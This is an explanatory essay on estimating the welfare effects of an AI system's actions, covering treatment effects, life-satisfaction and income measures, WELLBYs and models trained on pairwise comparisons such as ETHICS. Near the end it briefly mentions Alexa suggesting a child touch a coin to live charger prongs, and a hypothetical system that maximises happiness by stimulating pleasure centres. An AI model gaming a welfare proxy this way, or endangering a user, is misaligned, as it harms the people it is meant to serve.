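# Predicting how an AI system's actions affect human welfare

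## What a prediction of welfare effects consists of

The people responsible for an AI system that helps to run a public service, advise patients or hand out money want to know which of its possible actions will leave people better off, and by how much. Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Predicting an action's effect on welfare means estimating the difference between how people's lives will go if the system takes the action and how they would go if it didn't. Most of the methods come from economists and medical statisticians, who worked on this problem long before software was used for it.

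Public employment services in many countries already use predictive models to decide which jobseekers get support, as *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes. In Germany, the models predict who will be out of work for more than a year, a group that makes up about 15% of cases in the data behind *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025). Forecasting how long someone will stay unemployed is only part of predicting welfare effects, because it doesn't show what a course or a grant would change.

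An invented case makes the full problem easier to see. An employment service has 10,000 jobless people on its books, and an AI system chooses what each of them gets: a training course, a cash grant or counselling. The three cost the same per person. The system's estimates of their average effects over the following year, compared with no help, look like this (earnings leave out the grant itself, and life satisfaction runs from 0 to 10):

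| Action | Earnings, all 10,000 | Life satisfaction, all 10,000 | Life satisfaction, 6,000 who worked within the past year | Life satisfaction, 4,000 out of work for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | +€900 | +0.05 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Cash grant | +€100 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Counselling | +€500 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

### A causal model and a welfare function

Ranking the three actions requires a causal model and a welfare function. The causal model predicts each action's outcomes, such as earnings or life satisfaction, and the welfare function converts those outcomes into a single number. The table shows only the output of a causal model, so it doesn't determine which action is best. Training ranks first and cash last on earnings, but the order reverses on life satisfaction. If the service adds the two together, training ranks first when €1,000 of extra earnings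 counts for more than about 0.19 points of life satisfaction, and cash ranks first when it counts for less.

*Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2022) reports a similar comparison in Rwanda. Public lotteries assigned 1,848 poor, underemployed young people to receive a place in a training programme, a cash grant, both or neither. About a year and a half later, cash had done more than training of the same cost for income, consumption, assets and reported wellbeing. Training had done more only for business knowledge. The equal-cost comparison involves some extrapolation, because training turned out to cost less than even the smallest grant. An agency that judged the programmes by what people learned would choose training, even though cash did more for their living standards and wellbeing.

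The size of an effect can also depend on when it is measured. In *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022) found that most of the effects had faded by about half after three and a half years, a period that included Covid lockdowns. They could no longer tell the two programmes apart, except that the training programme had a slight lead on business knowledge.

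Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, write the split as a formula. Leaving out a constant for the value of running the programme at all, helping household i raises total welfare by

ΔSᵢ = μ(xᵢ) · (Δconsumptionᵢ + λ₁ · Δhealthᵢ + λ₂ · Δschoolingᵢ)

The Δ terms in the bracket are effects, which have to come from a causal model. The λs (the worth of health and schooling in units of consumption) and μ (the weight on a household with features x) are value judgements. Using data from PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, the three economists held the estimated effects fixed and changed the values. They found that a policymaker who cared only about schooling should put richer households first, while one who cared only about health should put indigenous households first.

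The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer welfare weights from how a programme ranks households. PROGRESA favoured indigenous households, but they gained so much more from the programme than other households did that its ranking is consistent with putting 11.7% less weight on their welfare. Inferring a programme's values therefore requires knowing its effects as well as its beneficiaries.

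An error in the causal model can do just as much damage. Suppose the invented service aims only to raise earnings, and €500 of the €900 estimated for training reflects the fact that people who signed up for the course were keener to work and would have earned more anyway. Statisticians call this confounding. The real effect of training is then €400, and counselling should have come first.

This sort of mistake is easy to make with real programmes. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) estimated how six Swiss programmes affected the risk of long-term unemployment. Vocational training and computer courses each cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. Job-search programmes, by far the most common, and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. These estimates come from administrative records and assume that the records include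 everything that influenced caseworkers' choices.

Other studies only partly agree with them. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024), which covers Swiss jobseekers from 2004 to 2018, also reports harm from short courses on topics such as job applications, but no significant medium-term effect of training courses. *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) reports that all three programmes it studied in Germany helped, placement services most. A system that assumed such programmes always help would sometimes predict a benefit where the actual effect was harm.

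### Potential outcomes

The phrase "would have gone without it" needs an exact meaning, and statisticians supply one with potential outcomes. Take one person and one action. Y(1) is the person's outcome if they get the action, and Y(0) is the outcome if they do not. The treatment effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Its average over a group is the average treatment effect,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average. In the table, the average treatment effect of cash on life satisfaction is 0.20. Over 10,000 people and one year that comes to 2,000 WELLBYs, a WELLBY being one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. This is the kind of answer that "by how much" asks for.

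Averages hide a good deal, so the system will also want the effect for people with particular features x, such as age, schooling or time out of work:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The technical term for this is the conditional average treatment effect. In the invented case, training slightly raises life satisfaction on average, but it makes the 4,000 people who have been out of work longest slightly worse off.

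Once the service has effects for each group, it can put a number on a whole decision rule, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each person. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) gives the standard expression for a choice between treating and not treating:

V(π) = Σ pₖ τₖ πₖ,

where pₖ is group k's share of the population, τₖ is the effect in that group and πₖ is the chance that the rule treats its members. The same sum works for three actions. Cash for everyone yields 0.20 points per person. Training for the 6,000 recent workers and cash for the other 4,000 yields 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.23, or 300 more WELLBYs for the same money.

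Two assumptions are implicit in the notation. The first is about what the "1" in Y(1) means. In the Rwandan trial, it meant the *offer* of training. Of the people offered training, 86% attended the first three weeks and 48% finished the technical module. An agency deciding whether to make offers needs the effect of the offer, but that number doesn't measure what a person would gain by finishing the course. The second assumption is that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people get, which is doubtful if several thousand graduates of the same course apply for the same jobs.

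A harder problem is that nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. If someone took the course, we can't observe what would have happened to them without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". With three actions and the option of doing nothing, the 10,000 jobseekers have 40,000 potential outcomes. The service will observe 10,000 of these, and more computing power will not recover the other 30,000.

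A forecast of one person's treatment effect therefore cannot be checked the way a weather forecast can, but researchers can check a forecast of the average effect. If the people who got the course resemble the people who did not, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates that effect. Assigning places by lottery makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences. Without a lottery, researchers have to argue that the groups are alike, and they may be wrong.

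### Predicting trouble and predicting help

Most machine learning does not face this problem, because it only predicts. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 turned birth and death records from Breslau into a life table. He could use it to price an annuity without any theory of why people die. But the table would have been useless for deciding whether a new medicine was worth giving.

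Sometimes a decision requires only a prediction. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella does not change the weather, and everyone knows what it does in the rain, so a forecast of rain is enough to decide. A doctor choosing a drug needs more than a forecast, because the doctor does not know the drug's benefit.

Agencies often decide whom a social programme should help first by predicting who will fare badly without it, which is an estimate of Y(0). Researchers call this risk-based targeting. But a programme can help some people more than others, so agencies also need to predict its effect on each person. Suppose one jobseeker has an 80% chance of still being out of work in a year, and a course would reduce that to 78%. Another has a 50% chance, and the course would reduce it to 30%. Risk-based targeting would give the first jobseeker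 priority, though the course would reduce the second's risk by ten times as much.

The evidence on how often this happens in practice is mixed. American unemployment offices have scored claimants by how long they seemed likely to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which Black and colleagues built a better predictor than other states had, but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

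In a field experiment on student aid, targeting students by risk score would have done worse than choosing them at random. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders to New York college students to renew their aid applications. In the 2017 round, reminding everyone raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of about 37%. Reminding only the half of students least likely to file would have captured less than a third of that gain, compared with about 50% if the half were chosen at random. Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would have captured about 68%. Targeting by risk would probably have done badly because a text message works on students who were already close to filing and does little for those who were far from it.

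People at higher risk of a bad outcome sometimes benefit more from help. Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2017), in *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes*, found that Swiss jobseekers with fewer employment opportunities benefited more from the programmes. In the widest comparison, *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials, including grants to very poor families in India, smaller school classes in Tennessee and an American job-training scheme. In most of the five, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, though the margins of error were wide. In the job-training trial, gains did not vary with risk.

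Sharma and Wilder also found that effects are hard to estimate, which is the main argument for using risk scores. Ranking people by effects estimated from the available features did clearly better than ranking them by risk in only one of the five trials, the one on class sizes. When the model could partly see the outcomes in advance, to imitate a much more accurate estimator, ranking by effect did better in all five. So the effect is the right quantity to predict, but there may be too little data to estimate it, and the general unpredictability of people's lives makes this harder.

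A risk model trained on an agency's past records also may not even estimate Y(0), because many of the people in those records got help of some kind. Zezulka and Genin point out that jobseekers with high risk scores may resemble people whom caseworkers once sent to ineffective programmes. Their simulation suggests how much an agency loses by predicting only risk. With the number of places in each programme unchanged, sending people to the programme with the largest estimated effect for them left long-term unemployment about 1.5 percentage points lower than assigning them at random. For Belgium, *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) estimates that reassigning people by estimated effect could increase their time in employment by up to 20% over 30 months. Both figures come from simulations, and no agency has yet put the rule into practice.

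An agency may still want to serve the worst-off first because it thinks they have the strongest claim. That is a view about the welfare function, and the agency can state it openly by giving their gains more weight. In Sharma and Wilder's trials, where targeting by effect worked at all, risk-based targeting typically did better only if a person at the 75th percentile of risk counted for at least four and a half times as much as a person at the 25th. They add that their comparison is consequentialist, meaning that it judges a policy by its results, and that someone who rejects this view may have good reason to target need directly.

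The same divide explains why researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, are interested in treatment effects. A system judged by its consequences needs estimates like these to rank its options, while one that follows rules or instructions needs them less. For example, the employment service could have its software offer courses to whoever has waited longest, without the software estimating anything, although whoever wrote the rule presumably had some guess about what courses do. People disagree about whether a system should act on such estimates at all.

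For a system that does use such predictions, someone first chooses a welfare measure and perhaps trains a model to score it. They then estimate the effects of each action, using an experiment where possible and ordinary records otherwise. Next they estimate the effects on other people, in later years and in new places. Where nobody has measured an action's effects, a model has to forecast them. The accuracy of all these estimates is limited by how predictable people's lives are. The system can choose an action only after these steps. Once it acts, it starts to change the people and records that its estimates came from, which bears on how much authority those estimates should have.

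## Choosing what to count as welfare

A welfare measure is the number an analyst uses to represent welfare, such as life satisfaction, income or years of healthy life. Switching from one measure to another can reverse the ranking of the actions, as it did in the hypothetical employment service example.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sets out the three main answers philosophers give to what the number should measure. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. An agency can't observe any of this directly for thousands of people, so it counts things it can observe.

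### Mood and life satisfaction

Hedonists measure welfare by momentary mood. Researchers message people at random times of day to ask how they feel, or ask them to recall the previous day hour by hour, and then average the answers. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) suggests momentary measures for passing events such as a trip to the cinema, which make people happier for an evening without changing how they see their lives. These measures are less useful when the benefits arrive slowly. A course that leaves a jobseeker tired and anxious for six months, and then leads to a job they like, scores badly if researchers only ask about mood during the course. Different feelings can also diverge, as mood and loneliness have in trials of chatbots.

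Surveys measure life satisfaction with a single question, usually some version of "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer from 0 to 10. The measure doesn't belong neatly to any of the three theories. It fits best with the view that a life goes well when the person living it judges, by their own standards, that it does. It appeals to agencies because people weigh work, health and family themselves, so no official has to. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) puts the average drop that goes with losing a job or a spouse at 0.7 points, which helps in judging the size of an effect of 0.1 or 0.2.

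People can get used to bad conditions, though, and then report that they are content. The question also misses small effects, so the UK government advises against using it for slight improvements in road safety. Nobody's answer changes when their yearly risk of dying falls by one in a million, even though such improvements save lives across a country. The question also does not suit children under ten, who make up about 11% of the UK population (Bahl, 2025, *How do you measure a child's wellbeing*).

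### Choices and income

Economists have traditionally preferred to infer welfare from what people choose, which fits the preference theory. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, describes the usual methods. Officials can use house prices near parks to estimate what people will pay for greenery, and the time and money visitors spend on reaching a free nature reserve to estimate what the visit is worth to them. Where no such behaviour exists, officials can ask people what they would pay, although the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

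Both methods assume that people know what will be good for them. Both also give more weight to people with more money, because a rich household can offer more for the same benefit.

One way to test stated preferences is to compare them with reported wellbeing. The wellbeing guidance includes a case from Anglian Water, a water company. When a sewer flooded the inside of a home, the residents' loss of life satisfaction was equivalent to £145,220, compared with a value of £101,500 from a survey of stated preferences. For sewer flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. Both methods gave flooding inside the home the higher value. Part of the gap between the methods may arise because the survey asked about reducing the risk of a flood, whereas the wellbeing figures came from floods that had happened.

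Different measures of welfare gave conflicting results on whether Facebook was good for people at all. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The answers could lead to real offers, so people had a reason to be honest. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. The mean implies that four weeks of Facebook are worth about $31 billion to all American users combined.

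The researchers then randomly chose which of about 1,700 users willing to leave for $102 or less would be paid to do so. Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. Their score on an index of subjective wellbeing, which included happiness, life satisfaction and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to those who stayed. (A standard deviation is the usual spread of an outcome across people.) Users therefore wanted a good deal of money to leave, even though leaving made them feel slightly better.

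One explanation is that people misjudge Facebook out of habit. Those who had left used the site less after the four weeks and asked for less money to leave again, which supports this explanation. But users may also care about things that a wellbeing index doesn't measure. The leavers knew less about the news, for example, and someone might reasonably accept a little more anxiety to be well informed. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and it excluded the users who valued the site most. Still, the 0.09 SD effect, though small, has the opposite sign to the $31 billion benefit, and a system that learned about people's welfare only from their clicks and purchases couldn't detect it.

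Income is a cruder version of the preference measure because it shows what people could buy rather than what they choose. Agencies like it because tax and benefit records already contain it. They usually adjust it for the number of adults and children in a household (equivalisation), since the same income gives a single person a higher standard of living than a family of four. Income still leaves out unpaid care, clean air and most of what is bad about losing a job. The UK government notes that lower income explains only part of why unemployed people are less happy than those in work. National income does not always track life satisfaction either. According to Britain's statistics office, the ONS, average life satisfaction moved broadly in line with GDP per head before the pandemic but diverged sharply from it during the pandemic.

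### Healthy years and lists of goods

Health agencies combine length and quality of life in one number. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. A treatment that raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years yields one QALY. The fractions usually come from surveys in which members of the public say how much life they would give up to avoid a condition, so this measure of a seemingly objective good, health, relies on stated preferences. Disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, measure lost health. They count the years people lose to early death, plus a fraction of each year they live with an illness, so a good programme averts them.

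Both units let an agency compare a vaccine with a hip replacement. Neither changes much when a programme ends someone's loneliness or finds them work, unless their health also improves. The fractions may also misstate how bad a condition is for patients, because healthy people imagining a disability tend to rate it worse than people who have lived with it for years. Choosing a health measure can also change how much future benefits count. British officials discount health gains by 1.5% a year and most other benefits by 3.5%. At those rates, a healthy year two decades away keeps about 74% of its value, while a pound of income keeps about 50%.

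An objective list can include any number of goods. The ONS tracks national wellbeing under headings that include health, education, the environment, social capital and governance. A country's score on such a list doesn't rise just because its people become content with poor schooling. But to choose between an action that improves schooling and one that improves health, a system needs weights for the goods on the list, and somebody has to supply them. The λs in the formula of Björkegren and colleagues were weights of this kind, and changing them changed which Mexican households ranked first. If officials choose the weights, they may also be counting things that the people concerned don't care about.

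### The WELLBY

The WELLBY, short for wellbeing year, comes closest to a single unit for measuring welfare. Raising one person's life satisfaction from 5 to 6 for a year yields one WELLBY, and so does raising ten people's by 0.1 each.

In its 2021 wellbeing guidance, the UK government valued one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Bahl gives the value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. In the guidance's example, a trial shows that a policy raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. That gain is worth 0.2 × £13,000, or £2,600 per participant per year, which officials can compare with the policy's cost. An MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury planned to update the guidance, and the Chancellor announced no new version (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

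The price of a WELLBY is a compromise between two sorts of evidence. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, officials chose the lower bound to match the price they already put on a QALY as closely as possible, and took the upper bound from research on what people would pay for higher life satisfaction. The WELLBY's value in pounds therefore depends partly on willingness to pay, even though some of its supporters see it as an alternative to that method.

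Analysts can also leave money out of the benefits and compare programmes by cost per WELLBY. The Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* does this for 31 policies in high-income countries. Mental health treatment saves more than it costs, while Britain's winter fuel allowance costs over $100,000 for each WELLBY. Dayson, Wilson and colleagues' *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing* applies the unit to a national scheme in England that connects patients with outdoor community activities.

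### Three assumptions behind the sum

Adding up WELLBYs requires the steps on the survey scale to be equal, so that going from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as going from 8 to 9. Different people also have to use the scale in about the same way. Comparing improvements to lives with prolonging them also requires a neutral point, the score at which living is no better or worse for a person than not existing. Samuelsson, Dupret and Kaiser, in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys*, call the evidence on all three critically scarce.

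The choice of neutral point can determine whether extending lives counts for more than improving them. Suppose a treatment gives someone ten more years at a satisfaction of 7. That is 70 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 50 if it is 2 and only 20 if it is 5. A counselling scheme that raises 40 people's satisfaction by one point for a year yields 40 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point lies, so it does less good than the treatment in the first two cases and more in the third. A hospital therefore can't ignore the neutral point, but an employment service can, since its courses seldom affect how long people live.

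*The Comparability of Subjective Scales* likens a subjective scale to a measuring stick whose length may differ between people or change over time. A randomised experiment removes much of this worry, because chance puts generous and harsh scorers into both groups alike. It doesn't help if the action itself changes how people use the scale. Someone who has finished a course of therapy may have a new idea of what a 7 means, so their score could change without their life having improved by that amount, or stay the same when it has improved.

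Most of the technical argument has been about whether the steps on a survey scale are equal. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) starts from the fact that survey answers have an order but the distances between them are unknown. If everyone in one group answers 5, while half of a second group answer 3 and half answer 8, the second group has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But the answers are also consistent with each step between 5 and 8 being only a third as large as the other steps. An 8 would then be worth 6, and the second group's average would fall to 4.5, below the first group's.

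In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, including how marriage, children and disability affect happiness and how happiness compares between countries. None of the findings followed from the order of the answers alone. Standard statistical models that add assumptions about the shape of the distribution don't establish them either, unless happiness has exactly the same spread in both groups being compared.

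*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) works out when stretching the steps on a happiness scale can reverse a result. If an action raises the share of people above every point on the scale, no stretching can turn the benefit into a harm, but some stretching can if the action moves some people up at the bottom and others down at the top. Whether a result reverses is therefore partly an empirical question about how uneven people's steps are.

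In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measured this unevenness by asking 1,127 adults in Britain and America to place the answers 0 to 10 along a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant when rating their lives. They then scored each person from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average was about 0.17. Roughly a third of respondents said they had meant the steps to be equal, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5. Other methods gave similar or lower figures, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height. This agreement helps support the result, since recalling what you meant by a 7 is a strange task.

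They next reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals. About 60% of the estimates can change sign if any stretching is allowed, and 25% can if the stretching is no more uneven than people's average. Even the 25% is close to a worst case, because the test searches for the pattern of gaps most damaging to the result. Almost none of the statistically significant results on which the papers' conclusions rested could change sign under plausible stretching. But even a little stretching can reverse a result when two groups have very different spreads, as in the invented example above, where the stretching scores only about 0.13.

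Kaiser and Lepinteur found a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use WELLBYs. The *ratio* between two effects, such as how bad unemployment is compared with a loss of income, can vary substantially even under mild stretching. An agency can usually trust a survey to show whether a programme raised life satisfaction, but the survey is much less reliable for judging how many pounds the gain is worth, or whether it is larger than another programme's gain among happier people. One proposed remedy is to compare medians, which no stretching can reorder, but medians can't be added up into a total. Another, from Liu and Netzer, uses response times, since people tend to answer faster when their true state is further from the border between two answers.

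### Adding up across people

Once each person has a welfare score, someone has to combine the scores. The usual method, which What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* describes, is utilitarian. It counts every person and every point on the scale equally, so raising one person from 2 to 3 is worth as much as raising another from 8 to 9. Even an agency that believes people use the scale perfectly could reject this method because it thinks the person at 2 has a stronger claim to help.

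Adding up raw income gains is a questionable way to measure welfare, because an extra $1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one. A common correction is to count the logarithm of income, which treats equal percentage rises as equally valuable. An extra $3,000 a year is a 20% rise for someone earning $15,000, worth ln(1.20) = 0.18, but only a 5% rise for someone earning $60,000, worth ln(1.05) = 0.05. By this measure, the same money does nearly four times as much good for the poorer person.

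The *Green Book* goes a little further. It multiplies each group's gain by a welfare weight,

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3,

where both incomes allow for household size. If the national median is $30,000, the group on $15,000 gets a weight of 2.46 and the group on $60,000 a weight of 0.41, so a dollar counts six times as much in the poorer group. The exponent, 1.3, is an estimate from international evidence of how fast the value of money falls as people get richer. Officials must show the results with and without the weights. Life satisfaction needs no such correction for income, since a rich person whose life is hardly better for an extra $3,000 will presumably report hardly any change.

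Weights of this size don't always put the poorest first, because the poorest may gain less. Suppose a grant raises earnings by $100 for a household on half the median income and by $300 for a household on the median. The poorer household's weighted gain is $246, which is still less than the other household's $300. The poorer household comes first only if the exponent is above about 1.6.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact Versus Deprivation*, studied this conflict using data from a charity's cash transfers to poor households in Kenya. They trained machine-learning models to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much it would gain from it. The two rankings differed enough that giving the cash to the poorest households was the better policy only for a planner with an extreme preference for redistribution. In Sharma and Wilder's five trials,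 by contrast, people at higher risk mostly seemed to gain more, so an agency would have to check which pattern holds in its own programme.

### When the measure picks the winner

Suppose another employment service must choose between two programmes that cost the same. Training raises a participant's earnings by $3,000 over the following year and their life satisfaction by 0.10 points. Counselling raises life satisfaction by 0.25 points but doesn't affect earnings. The service knows these effects exactly, but it still has to decide whether to measure welfare by income, which favours training, or by life satisfaction, which favours counselling. Further experiments on the two programmes would not settle that choice.

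The service might combine the measures by putting a price on a point of satisfaction. Counselling raises satisfaction by 0.15 points more than training does, so it comes out ahead if a point for a year is worth more than $3,000 ÷ 0.15, or $20,000. The British value of £15,920 is about $20,700 at $1.30 to the pound, which puts counselling slightly ahead. But the official range, updated in the same way, runs from roughly $16,000 to $25,000, so it includes values that favour either programme. If the participants live on half the national median income, the *Green Book* weight makes their $3,000 count as about $7,400, and counselling comes out ahead only if a point is worth more than $49,000. However, some of training's 0.10 points presumably came from the extra money, so adding the earnings counts that part twice, and correcting for this would improve the case for counselling.

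For a decision like this, it makes sense for the agency to use several measures, provided it picks the main one before seeing the results. With enough measures to choose from afterwards, almost any programme will come first on something. The measures should also have different weaknesses. If a programme changes how people answer surveys, two survey questions about happiness can both go wrong, while earnings records would be unaffected. If the measures agree on a winner, the agency doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute yet. Otherwise, the most useful thing to report is the price at which the ranking changes, which the UK government calls a switching value. Here it is $20,000 per point before any weighting. The people accountable for the service should debate whether a point is worth that much before anyone builds the system, because a model trained to score welfare will reproduce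 whatever trade-off is in its training data.

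## Training a model to score welfare

An agency can't survey people about every outcome its system might bring about, especially outcomes that haven't happened yet. Researchers have therefore trained models that take a description of a situation and return a number for how good it is for the person in it. Such a model, called a learned welfare function, scores outcomes but doesn't predict which outcomes an action will cause.

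### Learning from pairs

People find it hard to give situations consistent marks out of ten, especially when two situations are about equally good. They find it easier to say which of the two is better. Researchers collect thousands of these comparisons and adjust the model until its scores agree with them. If people prefer situation a to situation b, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

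Here u is the model's score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into the model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers a.

Suppose raters prefer a job ten minutes from home (a) to the same job two hours away (b). Before training, the model scores them u(a) = 0.2 and u(b) = 0.5. The gap, u(a) − u(b), is −0.3, so the model predicts a 43% chance that raters prefer a, and the loss is 0.85. Training then raises u(a) and lowers u(b). When the gap reaches 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. At a gap of 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05, so further training on this pair changes the scores little. Because one network produces all the scores, training on this pair also changes the scores of other descriptions that mention long commutes, so the model can score situations nobody has rated.

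The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss. A model trained this way has no neutral point, and it can't show whether prolonging a life is worth more than improving one.

The size of a gap between scores can also mislead, because it reflects how reliably people prefer one situation rather than how much better that situation is. Nearly everyone would rather win $101,000 than $100,000, so an accurate model could score the two far apart, though the extra $1,000 would hardly change the winner's life. If an agency added up these scores across 10,000 jobseekers as if they were WELLBYs, the total would partly reflect how much raters agreed. The surveys behind QALYs avoid this problem because the amount of life people would give up for better health measures how much better they consider it.

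### From ETHICS to current models

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used the pairwise method for the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a dataset that tests what models know about several moral theories. Online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. In one pair, someone goes on a first date, and their mother insists on getting text messages in one scenario and on coming along in the other. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs.

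The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, ordered 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing. On a harder set, filtered to remove superficial clues, it got 67.4% right. Another model, RoBERTa-large, got 79.5% of the ordinary pairs right but still made mistakes that no rater would make. It scored larger prizes lower, giving 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth as better than being in a severe car accident.

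*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same loss to short, silent videos. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight of nine people agreed about which clip was more pleasant. Their best model ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly, but only 44.6% of lists of three or four clips entirely correctly. The researchers asked workers which clip *other workers* would find more pleasant, so the labels are partly guesses about other people's feelings. A few seconds of pleasure is also a very narrow measure of welfare, and the researchers discourage using the data in real products.

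Language models can now do the ETHICS task without being trained specifically on its pairs. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025, since revised to include models from 2026) asked 13 models with downloadable weights to reason step by step and pick the better scenario. In English, their average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.87, and the best model scored 0.99. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2020 percentages, and some models may have been trained on the questions, which have been public for years. Still, the English version is now too easy to be useful for comparing good models.

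Predicting what real people report about their own lives is harder. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models facts such as a person's income, health and employment, drawn from a survey of 64,000 people in 64 countries, and asked for that person's life satisfaction. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while a simple regression was off by 1.37. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to other people in the same survey, and the language models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old. A more worrying result is that all the models did worst on people who rated their lives at 4 or below, who are among the people a public service most needs to understand.

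Other benchmarks grade a model's advice instead of its predictions. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses 1,229 questions across seven dimensions of a good life, including relationships, health and meaning. Language models grade the more subjective answers, so a high score on those answers means that another model rated the advice highly. This is weaker evidence that the advice helps than finding that people who followed it ended up better off.

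### A general-purpose wellbeing function

*Happiness*, part of the online textbook The AI Safety Book, proposes a more ambitious use for such models, as a general-purpose wellbeing function that would score every action open to an AI system by its effect on people's wellbeing. Its example is Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, which once suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted charger. A wellbeing function would give that suggestion a score of, say, −6, and the assistant would suggest something else.

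The function could also act as what the book calls an artificial conscience. The system goes on pursuing its usual goal, but each action with a wellbeing score below some threshold τ incurs a penalty γ:

adjusted value = Q(a) − γ if u(a) < τ, and Q(a) otherwise,

where Q(a) is the reward the system expects from action a. Suppose the coin challenge has an expected reward of 5, a harmless puzzle has 4, the threshold is −3 and the penalty is 10. The challenge's value drops to −5, and the system offers the puzzle.

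This is easier than ranking every action, because the function only has to recognise disasters. But RoBERTa-large would have failed even at that, since a threshold between its two scores would have blocked the car accident and allowed the death of everyone on Earth. The book also cites a trolley problem in which the model gave −4.6 to pulling a lever that would save three people and kill one, and −7.9 to doing nothing. That ranking matches the utilitarian answer, but given the model's other scores, it is weak evidence that the model understood the case.

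The coin example also makes the task look easier than it usually is. Everyone knows what a live prong does, so a model can infer the consequence from the description of the action. It can't infer the effect of "enrol this person in a computer course" this way, because that effect isn't in the sentence or in common knowledge.

The book concedes several other difficulties. Someone has to decide how to weigh short-term pain, such as studying, against long-term happiness, how much future people count, and how much risk to take with people's happiness. The scale is also daunting, because a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments if a psychological moment lasts three seconds, and a system may affect billions of lives. A powerful system told to maximise happiness might stimulate people's pleasure centres directly, which most people don't want. Counting autonomy as a good in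 its own right would help to rule this out, but then someone has to decide how much autonomy is worth.

The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that developers needn't wait for an agreed theory of wellbeing, since workable measures already exist, provided they remember that a measure isn't wellbeing itself. This argument is more convincing for testing systems than for training them, because training on a flawed measure can make the system worse, while testing with one gives developers a somewhat inaccurate report.

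### When to ask for the judgement

Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score replies, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that score highly. People usually judge the replies before anyone has acted on them. This hardly matters for a joke, but the effects on welfare of advice about a job or a large purchase come later.

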